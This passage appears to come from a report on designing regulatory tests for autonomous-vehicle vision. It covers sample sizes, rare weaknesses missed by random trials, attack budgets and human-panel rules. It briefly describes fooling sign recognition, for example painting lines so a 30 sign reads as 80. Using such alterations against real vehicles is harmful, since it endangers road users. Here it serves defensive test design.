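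The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but trials with people rarely meet that assumption. If 49 drivers each judge about 50 scenes, the test reaches the required number of answers, but a driver with poor night vision may miss several pedestrians for the same reason. Even a weak correlation of 0.02 between one driver's answers would almost double the number needed, to about 4,800. Every trial of the machine uses the same software, so testers have to vary the scenes.

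A non-inferiority test compares only totals, so the human drivers and the vision system should judge the same scenes. Testers can then count the hazards that only the system missed and set a separate limit for them.

### Weaknesses that random trials miss

A sample of 2,425 scenes gives a good estimate of how often a machine fails in general, but it is a poor way to find a rare weakness. Suppose a network fails on a particular arrangement of tape that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the scenes testers might draw. The chance that none of their random trials includes it is:

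**(1 − 1/10,000)^2,425 ≈ 0.78**

| Share of possible scenes with the weakness | Chance that 2,425 random trials all miss it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% |

Testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of encountering the 1-in-10,000 weakness at least once. If they did encounter it, they would record one more miss among roughly 50, and the machine would probably still pass.

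For rain or frost, this may be acceptable, but an attacker would search for exactly that arrangement of tape.

Hu's group did not design its tests to measure how easily someone could deliberately fool a vision system. Shen and colleagues state that they measure average performance over realistic changes and leave worst cases to research on attacks. The visual-change score is also much less useful when someone chooses the alteration. Attacks that people cannot see score zero, so they always fall within the range humans tolerate, but tests that use random noise and blur will almost never reproduce them. A visible attack may also score low yet change what people read. For example, closing the gaps in the 3 on a 30 sign with thin lines of paint changes little of the picture, but people then read 80. A tester cannot use a limit measured for frost to judge whether that sign would fool a careful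 driver.

### Searching for the worst case

To test resistance to attack, testers have to search for alterations that fool the vehicle, as an attacker would. Leonhard and colleagues already search in a similar way for bad conditions. Their software varies the road, the kind of disturbance and its strength, keeps the combinations that push a simulated car furthest from its lane, and tries new variations on them. By default, a search uses up to 7,500 runs of 30 seconds each, or about 62 hours of simulated driving.

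A search result means little unless everyone knows how hard the testers tried. A manufacturer whose vehicle survived 100 attempts has shown less than one whose vehicle survived 7,500. A regulator would therefore have to fix an attack budget, which sets out what the testers may do and how often. A budget for speed limit signs might look like this:

| Part of the budget | Hypothetical rule |
|---|---|
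| Materials | Black or white tape on no more than 10% of the sign |
| Knowledge | A full copy of the vehicle's perception software |
| Attempts | 7,500 simulated approaches for each sign |
| Confirmation | The alteration works on at least 8 of 10 real drives past the sign |

Confirmation on a real track excludes alterations that work only in the simulator.

Testers next need to show people the alterations that fooled the system, even if people coped well with a random sample. In *DILLEMA* (2025), a study of software that generates altered test pictures, people correctly classified 99.7% of 300 altered pictures chosen at random. But when shown 100 pictures that a network had misclassified, they considered only 82.7% valid. A search for the machine's errors also tends to find pictures that are hard for people. If testers counted every successful alteration as a breach, they would blame the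 machine for some errors that careful drivers would also make.

The panel should see the same altered signs as the vehicle, from the same distances and at the same speed. Its members should also see many untouched signs, and no one should see the same sign both with and without tape. The regulator can then calculate:

**breach rate = signs with an alteration that misleads the vehicle but not the panel / all signs tested**

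Suppose testers start with 500 signs and find an alteration that fools the vehicle on 60 of them. The panel reads 50 of the 60 correctly. The breach rate is 50/500, or 10%, under that attack budget.

On the other 10 signs, the panel also misread the first alteration that fooled the vehicle, but a different alteration might fool only the vehicle. The testers should keep looking for one until the budget runs out. Otherwise, a vehicle could do better on the test because the search stopped at a weakness that people share and missed a worse one.

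This 10% does not estimate how many signs a vehicle will misread on the road, because that depends on how many signs people attack. It also has no human counterpart, so the regulator could not use a non-inferiority test and would have to choose a maximum breach rate directly.

### When the panel disagrees

People often disagree about an altered sign, and the rule for handling disagreement can change the test result considerably. *GestaltBench* (2026) contains picture puzzles in which small cues form a larger figure. Seven people each answered half of a 120-puzzle sample. Of the 120 puzzles, 107 were solved by at least one person, but only 80 were solved by a majority. A machine required to solve every puzzle that any person solved would therefore face a third more puzzles than under a majority rule.

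Some researchers leave out pictures that people disagree about. *HumanSightBench* (2026), for example, revised or removed questions that people answered inconsistently or too slowly. This makes sense for comparing AI models, but a driving test without such scenes would lose many of the dark and cluttered ones where a vehicle most needs testing.

Another option is to take the median opinion. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), five people rated 250 artificially altered driving scenes for realism and physical plausibility on a scale of 1 to 5. The median rating was at least 4 for both in 228 scenes. Agreement was fairly high, at 0.78 for realism and 0.82 for plausibility, where 1 is perfect. But two of the five people can disagree completely with the others without changing the median. A regulator may not want to count a sign as readable by careful drivers if two in five of them misread it.

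A regulator could count a machine's error as a breach only if at least 90% of careful drivers would read the sign correctly. A small panel cannot establish this. If all five members of a panel read a sign correctly, the regulator can be 95% confident only that more than about 55% of careful drivers would. Reaching 90% with the same confidence takes at least 29 drivers, all of whom must read the sign correctly. Testing 60 altered signs this way would require at least 1,740 answers, and more if some drivers made mistakes.

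A 90% rule would excuse a vehicle that always misread a sign, even if only 15% of drivers misread it. The regulator could instead compare error rates sign by sign. If 15% of the panel misread a sign, the vehicle would be allowed to misread it on up to 15% of its approaches, plus a small margin. A vehicle that made the same mistake every time would fail, even though some careful drivers made it too. This rule would also limit the damage from a weakness shared by a whole fleet, but it would require a large panel and repeated drives past every sign.
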